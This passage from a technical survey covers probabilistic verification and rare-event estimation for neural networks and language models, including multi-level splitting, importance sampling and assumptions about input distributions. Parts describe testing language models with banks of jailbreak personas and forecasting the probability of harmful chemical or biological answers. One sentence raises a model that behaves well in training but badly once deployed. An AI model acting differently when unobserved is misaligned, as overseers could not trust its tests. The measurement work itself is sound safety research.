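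A certificate applies only to the distribution the researchers chose, and these distributions vary widely. *Lumos* uses one distribution of prompts with random jailbreak prefixes, to test whether a model treats groups of people differently, and another of questions generated from a medical knowledge graph. *BEAVER* (2025) pairs each base request with an adversarial system prompt from a bank of jailbreak personas and instructions. Each request has 100 to 200 possible system prompts, and every pair is equally likely. The resulting certificate doesn't cover personas outside the bank.

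*BEAVER* also judges prompts differently, because a language model picks its words at random and can answer the same prompt harmlessly on one run and harmfully on the next. It computes sound bounds on the probability of a bad output for each sampled prompt, then estimates how often that probability exceeds a limit. This is a two-level property of the kind defined earlier. In one experiment, a prompt counted as risky if the model would reveal an email address from the leaked Enron collection with a probability above 10%. The intervals for the five models overlapped, so the test could not show that any of them leaks less than another.

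Random testing can also hold the prompt fixed and vary only the model's answers. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) bounds the probability of a harmful answer to a single prompt. In one of its test settings, no sampled answer was harmful, so the Clopper-Pearson lower bound was zero, which holds trivially for any model. Proving that a rare harmful answer has nonzero probability takes methods designed for rare events.

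Other certificates concern a model's choice of tools, such as functions for searching a database. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) combines 1,000 trials per reported value, under a stated distribution, to compute a 95% upper bound on the probability that the model selects correctly. A low upper bound shows that the model fails often, but a high one does not show that it is reliable. Showing reliability requires a lower bound, which the paper computes for tool pools without distracting extra tools.

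Certification can take a lot of computation when each certificate covers only one prompt. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses randomized smoothing, which samples random variations of one harmful prompt. The samples are used to estimate how reliably the system still recognizes the prompt as harmful, and a mathematical argument turns this estimate into a guarantee against a limited set of attacks. Each prompt required a million samples, and certifying the 50 prompts in every configuration took about two weeks on eight graphics processors. The 99% confidence applies to each prompt separately, and a joint guarantee at that level for all 50 would need an error probability of 0.02% per prompt.

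A sample can also be too small to certify a strict limit. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), a model answers alone when its stated confidence is above a threshold and otherwise hands the question over. With an allowed error rate of 20%, the procedure certified only three combinations of model and question set. In the best one, a model with 14 billion parameters could answer 99.8% of a set of school science questions alone and got 8.1% of its answers wrong on the test data. With an allowed error rate of 10%, no combination passed, not even this one, because the sample was too small for the bound to fall below the limit.

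The same paper applied thresholds from the science questions to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. The error rate was 29.6 percentage points above the 20% limit for one model with eight billion parameters, but only 1.3 points above it for the model with 14 billion. A certificate from the science questions can't be used to predict either result, because the sampling covered only those questions.

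Failure counts are also less reliable for language models than for robots or aircraft. A program can check whether a network chose "forward", but deciding whether an answer is harmful takes a person or another model, and both make mistakes. The certificate then bounds the rate of answers that the judge flags. If the judge catches 80% of harmful answers, an upper bound of 1% on flagged answers allows a true rate of harmful answers of up to 1.25%. More samples do not reduce this error, and estimating it requires a separate test of the judge.

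## How are very rare violations estimated?

A sample without violations puts an upper limit on the violation probability but doesn't show how far below that limit the probability lies. After a million samples with no violations, the probability could be one in ten million or one in a trillion. A system that handles billions of inputs would produce hundreds of violations in the first case and probably none in the second. Two older statistical techniques, importance sampling and multi-level splitting, can tell such cases apart. Kahn and Harris described multi-level splitting in a 1951 paper on particle transmission. Both techniques steer the sampling towards violations and then correct the estimate for the bias this introduces.

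### Why plain sampling fails

The plain estimate of a violation probability $p$ is the share of violations among $N$ samples. Its relative error, the standard deviation divided by the true value, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pN}} .$$

When violations are rare, estimating their probability $p$ from $N$ random samples gives a relative error of about $1/\sqrt{pN}$, where $pN$ is the expected number of violations. A relative error of 10% therefore requires about 100 violations, however rare they are. This takes 10,000 samples if the probability is 1%, 100 million if it is one in a million and 100 billion if it is one in a billion. For a classifier that needs 3 milliseconds per image, 100 million samples would take three and a half days and 100 billion would take nine and a half years.

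### Splitting a rare event into common ones

Webb and colleagues adapted multi-level splitting to neural networks. Their function $s$, which is zero or more exactly when the property fails, also serves as a score, because it rises as an input gets closer to a violation. Splitting places a series of levels $-\infty = L_0 < L_1 < \dots < L_K = 0$ on that score and uses the identity

$$P\big(s(x) \ge 0\big) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} P\big(s(x) \ge L_k \,\big|\, s(x) \ge L_{k-1}\big) .$$

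Each factor is the chance that an input above one level is also above the next. If the levels are close together, a modest sample is enough to estimate it. The adaptive version chooses the levels as it runs.

1. Draw $N$ inputs from the stated distribution and compute their scores.
2. Set the next level at the score that the top tenth of the inputs reach, or at 0 if that score is already positive. Record the share of inputs at or above the level.
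3. Discard the inputs below the level and copy randomly chosen survivors until there are $N$ inputs again.
4. Move every input by a random walk. Each step proposes a small random change and accepts it only if the score stays above the level. For a non-uniform distribution, the step may also fail if it leads to a less likely input.
5. Go back to step 2 until the level reaches 0, then multiply the recorded shares.

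The random walk is necessary because the copies start out identical to the few inputs they were made from. After enough steps they spread out over the whole region above the level, so the next share is measured over that region and not just those few inputs.

Suppose a network outputs $x_1 + x_2$ on the unit square, and an output above 1.9986 is a violation. The violating inputs fill a triangle in one corner with an area of one in a million, so 10,000 random inputs have a 99% chance of including none of them. But the top tenth of those random inputs have outputs above about 1.553. Among inputs above 1.553, the top tenth lie above 1.859, and repeating this step gives levels of 1.955, 1.986, 1.9955 and 1.9986. Each of the six levels keeps a tenth of the inputs above the previous one, so the probability of a violation is $0.1^6$, or one in a million.

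If the random walk produced independent inputs, the relative error of this estimate would be about 7%. Estimating a probability of one in a trillion would take twelve levels, with a relative error of 10%, whereas plain sampling would need $10^{14}$ inputs for the same accuracy.

The random walk requires many network evaluations, however. Webb and colleagues used 10,000 inputs and 1,000 steps per input, or ten million evaluations per level, so the five refills in the example would take 50 million. If the violation probability is one in a million, a plain sample of that size would contain about 50 violations, for a relative error of 14%. Splitting is only slightly better than plain sampling at that probability, but its advantage grows quickly as violations become rarer.

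If no input violates the property, the levels keep moving towards zero without ever reaching it. Webb and colleagues therefore set a floor for the running product. Because the product can only fall, the algorithm stops once it drops below the floor and reports a probability of zero. In one experiment the floor was $e^{-250}$, or about $10^{-109}$. The violating cube described earlier, at one part in $10^{236}$, is far below that floor, so splitting would report zero there.

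### The vehicle-collision network

The main test used a small six-input network that classifies whether the paths of two cars will collide. The network comes with 500 properties, and exact verifiers had already shown that 172 can be violated and 328 cannot. Webb and colleagues ran splitting on all 500 and compared it with plain sampling, using ten billion samples per property.

Both methods estimated a violation rate of zero for all 328 properties that hold. Plain sampling also estimated zero for eight of the 172 properties that do not hold, while splitting found violating inputs for all 172. If a property's violation rate were 5 in ten billion, ten billion samples would contain no violations less than 1% of the time, so the rates for these eight are probably lower.

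The experiment is good evidence that splitting finds rare violations in a network this small. It is weaker evidence that the estimated rates are accurate, because ten billion samples give an accurate comparison only for the more common violations. Webb and colleagues compared the two methods where the rate was above about 3 in ten million, and the estimates agreed closely. No independent check confirms the estimates for the eight rarest properties.

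They report that splitting typically takes 3 seconds and plain sampling takes 3 minutes. For a property that fails on 1% of inputs, a few thousand plain samples are enough, so most of the 3 minutes is unnecessary.

Larger networks needed longer random walks. For handwritten digits, 1,000 steps per input gave accurate results, but colour photographs, which have about four times as many input values, needed more. On a network with about two million parameters, splitting took 5 to 15 minutes per estimate, and its results agreed with those from an hour of plain sampling.

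Splitting can also track how a network's violation probability changes during training. Webb and colleagues applied it to a digit classifier as it was trained to withstand changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The violation probability for changes of up to 0.2 also fell, but for changes of up to 0.3 it began to rise after about 20 passes through the data. A conventional verifier ran out of memory at both 0.2 and 0.3.

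### What a splitting estimate lacks

The estimate from a single splitting run has no confidence level, because there is no equivalent of the Clopper-Pearson bound for runs of finite length. Theory shows only that the estimate is right on average if the random walk samples perfectly above each level and the score has no ties, and real random walks are imperfect. In theory, keeping half of the inputs at each level gives lower variance than keeping a tenth, but in the collision experiments it introduced a bias, which longer walks reduced.

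Violations in an isolated pocket cause a worse problem. Suppose the pocket has a probability of one in a million and lies far from a broad region of inputs whose scores come close to zero without reaching it. If each run starts with 10,000 random inputs, none of them lands in the pocket in 99% of runs. All the inputs then move toward the broad region, the random walk's steps are too small to reach the pocket, and the algorithm returns an estimate of zero. In the other 1% of runs, an input in the pocket remains after all the others are discarded, and the estimate is about one in 10,000, which is a hundred times too high.

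The average over many runs is correct, as the theory requires, but almost every single run is wrong. Repeating the run doesn't reliably reveal the problem, because thirty runs would all return zero about 74% of the time. Five million plain samples would find this pocket with 99% probability, so it is worth drawing a large plain sample as a check wherever the network is fast enough. A non-zero answer from splitting is reliable as a refutation, because it comes with violating inputs.

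### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, with density $\tilde p$, under which violations are common. It then gives each violating input a weight that corrects for the change:

$$P_{x \sim D}\big(f(x) \notin Q\big) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \tilde D}\left[\mathbf{1}\{f(x) \notin Q\}\,\frac{p(x)}{\tilde p(x)}\right] .$$

Suppose a network has one input with a standard normal distribution and violates its property when the input is above 4, which happens 3.2 times in 100,000. If the verifier samples from a normal distribution centred at 4 instead, half of the inputs are violations. Each violation $x$ gets the weight $e^{8-4x}$, which is 0.00034 at $x = 4$ and 0.000006 at $x = 5$. Samples that satisfy the property get zero, and the average over all samples is an unbiased estimate of the violation probability. About 450 samples are enough for a relative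 error of 10%, compared with 3.2 million for plain sampling.

If inputs below −4 are violations too, the true probability doubles. The shifted distribution produces such an input about six times in $10^{16}$ samples, so every practical run still gives 3.2 in 100,000, half the true value. The weights look as well behaved as before, and nothing in the output reveals the error. If an input below −4 were sampled, its weight would be more than 26 billion and the estimate would be far too high.

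Drawing half of the samples around −4 would fix this, but this requires knowing that the second region exists. *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2020) assumes Gaussian inputs and a piecewise linear network, such as one built from ReLU layers. It finds the regions with a solver for mixed integer programming, a form of optimization in which some variables must be whole numbers, so that a 0 or 1 can record whether each ReLU is on.

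The solver first finds the most likely violating input. The method then draws a flat boundary through this point and excludes the side away from the centre of the distribution. The solver repeats this search on the remaining inputs until it finds no more violations. In the example, it would find 4 and −4 and stop. The sampler then draws from a mixture of Gaussians, one centred at each point the solver found.

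Bai and colleagues prove that as the violation becomes rarer, the number of samples needed for a given relative error grows far more slowly than with plain sampling. This result holds in the limit, so it gives no confidence level for a particular run. If the first query of the search finds no violating input, the probability of a violation is exactly zero, which neither splitting nor plain sampling can establish.

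This safeguard requires the solver to solve the worst-case problem before sampling begins, and again for each further region. Importance sampling with the safeguard is therefore practical only for networks small enough for an exact yes/no verifier. Webb and colleagues chose splitting partly because importance sampling is known to scale badly with the number of inputs.

### Outputs too rare to sample from a language model

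A language model's input is text, which can't be changed in small random steps the way numbers can. Wu and Hilton (2024), at the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research organisation, set up a simplified version of the problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. One of their motives is that a model might behave well in training but badly once deployed, so that no test during training would show the bad behaviour.

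Wu and Hilton used three small models with one, two and four layers, and eight prompt distributions in which every token (a word or piece of a word) is independent of the others. Each method had to estimate how often a given token is the model's top choice for the next position. Wu and Hilton ran 4.3 billion random prompts to get reference values. For each model and distribution, they picked 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each method only 65,536 model calls per estimate.

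Two of the methods use importance sampling. One raises the probability of prompt tokens that push the model towards the target, treating each position separately. The other changes one token of the prompt at a time in a random walk, so it can also find tokens that have an effect only in combination.

A third method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), records the model's activations just before the output layer instead of searching for prompts. It splits each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts, then pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. This would be valid if the parts were independent, but uncorrelated parts can still be dependent.

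Wu and Hilton found that both kinds of importance sampling beat QLD, which beat a simple Gaussian fit. They still consider methods like QLD promising, because importance sampling fails when nobody can find a prompt that triggers the output. For example, if a model computed a cryptographic hash of its prompt, finding a prompt for a given output would be infeasible, but the output's probability would be easy to estimate by treating the hash as random.

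The ranking depends on how the errors are scored. Many raw estimates were zero, where the main loss function is infinite. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which would be unknown in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) rescored the same benchmark without this adjustment, using a loss that stays finite at zero. Both importance sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while QLD overestimated probabilities, especially for those tokens.

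Parulekar and Liu also tested a new method that applies splitting to the activations, where small random steps are possible. The score is the target token's margin over the highest-scoring other token. With a loss that penalises overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method beat all the others on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. With a loss that penalises underestimates much more, QLD did better than splitting because it tends to overestimate. Wu and Hilton's loss is of this second kind. It is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high.

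Splitting on activations needs a distribution over activations for its random walk. Parulekar and Liu fit one that treats the coordinates as independent, and some of the activations the walk reaches may not correspond to any text. They call their results diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds. The reference values are also noisy at the lowest probabilities, since 4.3 billion prompts produce only about four occurrences of a one-in-a-billion token. All of these experiments concern single tokens from models with at most four layers.

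### Whole answers from large models

Later work extends both techniques to complete answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to estimate how likely a model is to answer a single prompt harmfully when such answers rarely turn up in a sample. The method changes the model's activations to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, samples from that version and reweights the answers to match the original model. As with importance sampling in general, the estimate is likely to be too low if the original model can give a kind of harmful answer that the unsafe version rarely gives.

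*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies splitting across prompts and needs only the model's replies. Its tool, RareTrap, draws 200 random numbers and maps them to a 40-token prompt, using the list of tokens and their numerical representations in a second, "surrogate" model. Small changes to the 200 numbers serve as random-walk steps. The score is a measurable feature of the reply, such as its length. Each run starts with 200 replies and stops if at least 20 are violations. Otherwise, it extends the first level to 1,000 replies and adds 900 for each further level.

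The table gives estimates of the probability that a reply is at least 20,000 tokens long. Replies this long waste computation and usually mean that the model is stuck.

| Model | Surrogate | Estimated probability | Replies used |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | itself | 30.5% | 200 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-0.6B | 1.8% | 1,900 |
| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.39% | 2,800 |
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning effort | Qwen3-0.6B | 1.3% | 1,900 |
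| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning effort | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.034% | 3,700 |

Splitting adds little in the GPT-5.4 row, because 1,900 plain samples would already contain about 25 such replies. It is more useful in the last row, where 3,700 plain samples would contain about one such reply.

The first two rows differ by a factor of 17, although the model is the same. The surrogate determines which prompts are likely, and the choice of surrogate changed estimates by up to two orders of magnitude across the experiments. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the figures as comparisons under a common prompt distribution, not as failure rates in real use.

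They compared RareTrap with plain sampling in four settings, and the average of five runs fell within the 95% interval each time. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities these checks cover. They also acknowledge that ties bias the estimate. RareTrap assumes that exactly a tenth of the replies pass each intermediate level. If 15% pass because many replies have the same length, the factor should be 0.15, and using 0.1 makes the estimate a third too low at that level. Webb and colleagues' version avoids this error by counting the replies or inputs that pass.

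### From a small test to a large deployment

Developers often test a model on a thousand queries and then release it to users who send billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) extrapolates from the test to the deployment. It measures each test query's elicitation probability, the chance that one random answer to the query shows the unwanted behaviour. Even a query that the model almost always refuses has some chance of producing the behaviour, so a test with no bad answers can still help estimate the risk.

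Jones and colleagues model how the highest elicitation probabilities grow with the number of queries. They convert each probability $p$ to the score $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that the top scores rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries, so they fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

For example, suppose the top 1% of test queries have an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-6}$ and the top 0.1% at least $10^{-4}$. Going from 100 queries to 1,000 then multiplies the size of the exponent by two thirds, from 6 to 4. A straight-line extrapolation repeats this for every further factor of ten, giving 2.67 at 10,000 queries and 1.78 at 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries should therefore draw a bad answer about 1.7% of the time.

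To test the forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then used 100 to 1,000 of them to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. For most experiments the behaviour was one specific harmful answer, whose probability a model can compute directly. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time.

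The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Larger tests gave better forecasts, with 86% falling within a factor of ten when 900 queries were used to forecast behavior over 90,000.

A deployment can be risky even if each query carries little risk. If each of 100,000 queries has a one-in-100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. Forecasts of this combined risk, made from 1,000 test queries, had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

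In a smaller experiment closer to real misuse, any reply that contained a key word for the substance counted as harmful, so computing each query's elicitation probability took 100 to 500 sampled replies. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would elicit a harmful reply more than half the time.

All these tests stop at deployments a thousand times larger than the test set, because checking a forecast for billions of queries would require running billions of queries. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend further, but going from a thousand queries to a billion means extrapolating by a factor of a million from ten points. The test and deployment queries also came from the same distribution in every experiment, so the measured errors do not include the effect of users asking for different things than the testers did.

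## What does the choice of input distribution assume?

Every probability in the previous sections refers to a stated input distribution. A verifier takes that distribution as given, and a different one can change the probability greatly. In *Probabilistic verification of neural networks*, Goubault, Putot and Pifarré-Esquerda analyze a small network with two inputs, $x_1$ between −2 and 2 and $x_2$ between −1 and 1. They bound the probability that one of its outputs, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$, is at least 2. This happens exactly when $x_1 \ge 1$, as one can check by hand. If $x_1$ is uniform on its range, the probability is 25%. If $x_1$ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2/3, so that the range covers three standard deviations on each side, the probability is about 6.7%.

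### Uniform on a box

Marzari and colleagues' violation rates for the aircraft networks give equal weight to every point of a box with five inputs: the intruder's distance, direction and heading, and the two aircraft's speeds. They suggest using the rate to estimate the probability of an unsafe action. The estimate is correct only if all encounters in the box are equally common, so that an intruder is as likely to fly straight at the aircraft as away from it, at any speed the box allows. This is unlikely because air traffic follows routes and speed limits.

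What counts as uniform also depends on how we describe the inputs. Suppose that intruders are between 0 and 60,000 feet away. If their distance is uniform, 10% of them are within 6,000 feet, where collisions are most likely. If their horizontal position is instead uniform over the surrounding circle, only 1% are that close, because a circle with a tenth of the radius has a hundredth of the area.

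The violation rate within a box of inputs doesn't measure how often the aircraft enters that box. Network 4_3 violates its property on 1.43% of the box that covers encounters with a distant, much slower intruder. If one encounter in 10,000 falls in this box, and those encounters are uniformly distributed within it, the network violates the property in about 1.4 of every million encounters.

Goubault and colleagues give each aircraft input an independent normal distribution, centred on the middle of its range with a standard deviation of one sixth of the range. The probability that all five inputs lie in the middle third of their ranges is then 15%, compared with 0.4% under uniform inputs. The probability that all five lie in the outer third (the sixth at each end) is about 28,000 times lower than under uniform inputs. A network that fails mainly in the corners of the box will look much safer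 than it would under uniform inputs. The centre of each distribution comes from the way the property is written, and flight records may show that typical encounters lie elsewhere.

### Noise around an image

Adversarial density assumes uniform noise in a norm ball. In high dimensions, almost all of a ball's volume lies near its surface. With $d$ inputs, the fraction of the volume within 99% of the radius is $0.99^d$, which is 98% for two inputs but only 0.04% for a 784-pixel image. Sampling from the ball therefore almost always produces noise of nearly the maximum size. A network could misclassify every image with noise below 90% of the radius, and this would add only about $10^{-36}$ to the violation rate.

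The meaning of "maximum size" depends on the distance measure. Under Euclidean distance, the total noise is nearly the maximum in almost every sample. If distance is the largest change to any pixel, at least one pixel changes by nearly the full $\varepsilon$, but pixels change by only half of $\varepsilon$ on average.

Independent Gaussian noise on each pixel behaves similarly. With a standard deviation of $\sigma$ per pixel, the noise on 784 pixels has a Euclidean size of about $28\sigma$, almost always between $25\sigma$ and $31\sigma$. Choosing $\sigma$ or the radius therefore means choosing a single noise level to test. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, measured the effect of this choice on a classifier of small photographs. Uniform noise of up to 4 grey levels per pixel, out of 255, changed the label in 0.29% of cases, and noise of up to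 16 grey levels changed it in 2.74%.

The noise may also depend on the image. Wang and colleagues point out that cameras produce more noise in dark areas, and that motion blur depends on how fast an object moves. Gaussian noise with the same distribution for every image suits errors such as electronic noise, but not blur.

### Uniform over all images

A tester who wants to cover a classifier's whole input space might give every possible image the same probability. With 784 pixels and 256 grey levels, almost all of the roughly $10^{1888}$ possible images look like television static. An image's average brightness then has a mean of 127.5 and a standard deviation of 2.6. The handwritten digits in MNIST have an average brightness of about 33, and the chance that a uniformly random image is this dark is less than one in $10^{90}$. A violation rate over all images therefore measures almost entirely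 how the classifier behaves on static, even if the property is about digits.

### Errors that occur together

Most of these distributions treat the inputs as independent, which makes the mathematics easier and the probability of combined errors very small. Suppose two sensors each give a bad reading with probability 0.001, and a network fails exactly when both readings are bad. If the errors are independent, the network fails with probability 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. If both sensors give bad readings for the same reason, such as fog or a shared power supply, the probability can be as high as 0.001. It can also be zero, if one sensor gives a bad reading only when the other works.

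Testing each sensor separately cannot distinguish these cases. If a shared cause makes both sensors fail together once in 100,000 readings, the probability of a joint failure is about eleven times higher than under independence, although each sensor still fails once in 1,000 readings. To rule out a joint failure rate of one in 100,000 with 99% confidence, testers need about 460,000 joint readings in which the sensors never fail together.

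The effect is larger with many inputs. In the earlier tail-bound example with a 784-pixel image, assuming independent noise reduced the required margin from $784\,\varepsilon$ to about $120\,\varepsilon$. Now suppose that all the weights equal 1 and that a change in lighting shifts every pixel by the same random amount, drawn uniformly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. The score then falls by more than $120\,\varepsilon$ whenever the shift is below $-0.153\,\varepsilon$, which happens 42% of the time. Each pixel's noise is still bounded and symmetric around zero.

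Independence causes a different problem for the definition by Mangal and colleagues, which draws two inputs from the real distribution and compares their outputs only if the inputs are close. If the draws are independent, close pairs almost never occur. For two uniformly random 784-pixel images, the chance that no pixel differs by more than a tenth of the brightness range is $0.19^{784}$, or about one in $10^{565}$. In practice, pairs of similar images occur because the images are related, like consecutive frames from a camera. A realistic version of the definition would need a distribution over pairs.

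### Distributions fitted to data

Engineers can fit a distribution to measurements instead of guessing one. The fit is most reliable where there are many measurements, but violations often occur in the tails, where there are few. Suppose that a sensor's errors are normal except once in 10,000 readings, when a loose contact produces a very large error. An engineer who fits a normal distribution to 1,000 readings has a 90% chance of seeing no such error. If the network fails when the error exceeds five standard deviations, the fitted distribution gives a violation probability of 0.00006%. The true probability is about 0.01%, or 175 times higher.

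Without assuming a shape for the distribution, an engineer with 1,000 readings can use the zero-failure rule to conclude only, with 99% confidence, that unseen errors make up less than about 0.46% of the total. Any smaller probability comes from the formula the engineer chose for the distribution.

When the inputs are images, a generative model, a network trained to produce new examples resembling its training data, can define the input distribution instead of a formula. Its random inputs are usually independent Gaussian numbers, so a verifier can attach the generative model to the front of the tested network and treat the two as one network with simple inputs. The result applies to the images the model produces. A model trained on 100,000 road scenes has little basis for estimating how often a one-in-a-million scene should appear, and it may also produce images that no camera would capture.

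Mangal and colleagues expect the real input distribution to be unknown in most cases, and say that proving the property for a standard distribution is still useful. This is reasonable for finding a network that fails often under every plausible distribution. It is less convincing when the probability of failure is small, because a small probability depends heavily on the tails of the chosen distribution.

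### A record of expected use

Reliability engineers often describe a system's inputs with an operational profile, which lists the situations the system will meet and how often it will meet each one. For a warehouse robot, the profile might look like this:

| Situation | Share of readings | Violation probability in that situation |
|---|---|---|
| Open aisle | 90% | 1 in a million |
| Close to shelves | 9% | 1 in 100,000 |
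| Close to people | 1% | 1 in 1,000 |

The overall violation probability is the sum of each situation's share of readings times its violation probability, about 1.2 in 100,000 here. Readings close to people contribute 85% of this probability, although they make up only 1% of all readings. Testers can also sample each situation separately. If they sampled from the profile as a whole, they would need about 460,000 readings to collect 4,605 close to people, enough to establish a bound of one in 1,000 for that situation if none of the 4,605 is a violation.

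If the warehouse gets busier and readings close to people rise from 1% to 5%, while readings in open aisles fall by the same amount, the overall probability rises to 5.2 in 100,000. The engineer can calculate this without testing the network again. If the engineer doesn't know the shares at all, the only safe figure is the highest violation probability in the table, one in 1,000.

The profile still needs an input distribution within each situation. Because the profile comes from past use or predictions, it also leaves out situations that nobody has recorded or thought of.

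### When real inputs follow another distribution

Suppose that a certificate refers to a distribution $D$, but the network's inputs in use follow $D'$. The total-variation distance between the two is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any event $A$:

$$\mathrm{TV}(D, D') = \sup_{A}\,\big|P_{D}(A) - P_{D'}(A)\big| .$$

A violation is one such event, so its probability cannot change by more than this distance:

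$$\big|P_{x \sim D'}(f(x) \notin Q) - P_{x \sim D}(f(x) \notin Q)\big| \le \mathrm{TV}(D, D') .$$

Suppose a driving network is certified to violate its specification with probability at most one in a million in clear weather, but 1% of the images in use show fog. The total variation distance between the certified and real distributions is then at most 0.01, so the real violation probability can be as high as 1.0001%, about 10,000 times the certified figure. It gets close to that bound if the network fails on every foggy image. If the network fails on one foggy image in 100, the real probability is about one in 10,000, still 100 times the certified figure.

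This bound would keep the certificate accurate to within a factor of two only if the distance were at most one in a million. Even to rule out a single unexpected situation that makes up a millionth of the inputs, at 99% confidence, the testers would need 4.6 million real inputs in which it never appears. With that many real inputs, they could test the network on them directly, without the assumed distribution.

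Total variation can overstate the danger when the distribution changes only slightly in shape. If normally distributed noise has a standard deviation 10% larger than assumed, the total variation distance is 4.6%. For a network that fails when the noise exceeds five of the assumed standard deviations, the violation probability rises almost tenfold, from 0.6 to 5.5 in a million, but this increase is far smaller than the 4.6 percentage points that the distance allows.

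Limiting how much more likely any input can be under $D'$ than under $D$ gives a better bound for small probabilities. If no region of inputs is more than ten times as likely under $D'$, a violation probability of one in a million under $D$ can rise to at most one in 100,000. No such limit exists if $D'$ includes situations that $D$ rules out, such as fog. The limit is also too large to be useful when $D$ is uniform over images and $D'$ is the distribution of real digits, because some regions are more than $10^{90}$ times as likely under $D'$.

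### Bounds for many distributions at once

A verifier can compute bounds that hold for a family of input distributions rather than just one. Branch and bound does this to some extent, because it uses only the probability of each box. In the earlier example with output $x_1 + x_2$ and mostly small inputs, the bounds of 0.04% and 0.36% hold however the probability is spread within each piece of an input's range, as long as the inputs are independent.

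A probability box, or p-box, describes such a family for one input. It consists of two limits on the cumulative distribution, the probability that the input is at most $x$:

$$\underline{F}(x) \le P(X \le x) \le \overline{F}(x) \quad \text{for all } x .$$

For example, an engineer may know that $x_1$ in Goubault and colleagues' network is normal with mean 0 and a standard deviation somewhere between 0.5 and 0.66. The probability of $x_1 \ge 1$ is then between about 2.3% and 6.5%. If the engineer knows only the range of $x_1$, the probability could be anything from 0 to 1. Goubault and colleagues also mention a sensor that adds random noise to a true value known only to lie in some interval. A p-box can treat the true value as unknown and the noise as random in the same calculation.

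Their verifier replaces each p-box with a list of intervals and their probabilities, without assuming where in an interval the input lies. It takes every combination of intervals across the inputs, multiplies their probabilities, and sends the combination through the network as a zonotope, a box-like shape with slanted sides that captures how neurons depend on each other. A combination adds its probability to the lower bound on the probability of an unacceptable output if all of its outputs are unacceptable, and to the upper bound if any of them might be.

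On nine aircraft networks, this took 40 to 52 seconds with 600,000 combinations of intervals, and the upper bounds ranged from 2.0% to 13.6%. For network 1_6, the upper bound was 2.0%, while ProbStar, which propagates Gaussian distributions, estimated the probability at 0.002%. These tests used independent inputs with known normal distributions, so they show that the method runs on networks of this size but not how wide the bounds become when the distributions are only partly known.

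Chwiałkowski, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks with Sampling-Based Probability Box Propagation*, attribute the loose bounds to sending whole sets through the network. They instead send sample points from the p-boxes through it and prove, with error bounds, that the results accurately represent the output uncertainty if the samples cover the p-boxes densely enough. They apply the method to the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, both to verify properties and to assess how loose the set-based bounds are.

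### When the dependence is unknown

P-boxes for individual inputs do not describe how the inputs depend on each other. In the example with $x_1 + x_2$, where each input exceeds 0.75 with probability 2%, the upper bound of 0.36% assumes independence. Without that assumption, $x_1$ can be between 0.75 and 1 while $x_2$ is between 0.5 and 0.75 with probability 2%, and the reverse can hold with probability another 2%. All of these inputs can be violations, so the upper bound rises to 4%. The lower bound falls to zero, because a large value of one input may always come with a small value of the other.

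Bounds for unknown dependence can also be wider than necessary. In Goubault and colleagues' small network, the probability of $x_1 \ge 1$ doesn't depend on $x_2$, so it is about 6.7% whether or not the inputs are independent. A simpler version of their method, which uses intervals instead of zonotopes, gives an upper bound of 20% for independent inputs and 59% for unknown dependence, an increase that comes entirely from the method.

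Engineers who know something about the dependence can describe it with a copula, a function $C$ that joins the distributions of individual inputs into a joint distribution. For two inputs, $C(u, v)$ is the probability that the first lies in the lowest share $u$ of its distribution and the second in the lowest share $v$ of its own. In the sensor example, let a bad reading be one in the top 0.1% of each sensor's distribution. The probability that both readings are bad is then

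$$1 - 0.999 - 0.999 + C(0.999, 0.999) .$$

For independent sensors, $C(u, v) = uv = 0.998001$, which gives a joint probability of one in a million. The highest value $C$ can take here is 0.999, which gives a joint probability of 0.001, and the lowest is 0.998, which gives zero. An engineer who can show that $C$ lies between 0.998001 and 0.998011 can bound the joint probability between 1 and 11 in a million.

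*Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification* (Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot, 2026) extends this to networks. It allows a range of copulas and a range for the probability of each interval, so an engineer could enter "between 1% and 5% of readings are close to people". The method passes these ranges through each layer and gives bounds on the violation probability that hold for every compatible distribution.

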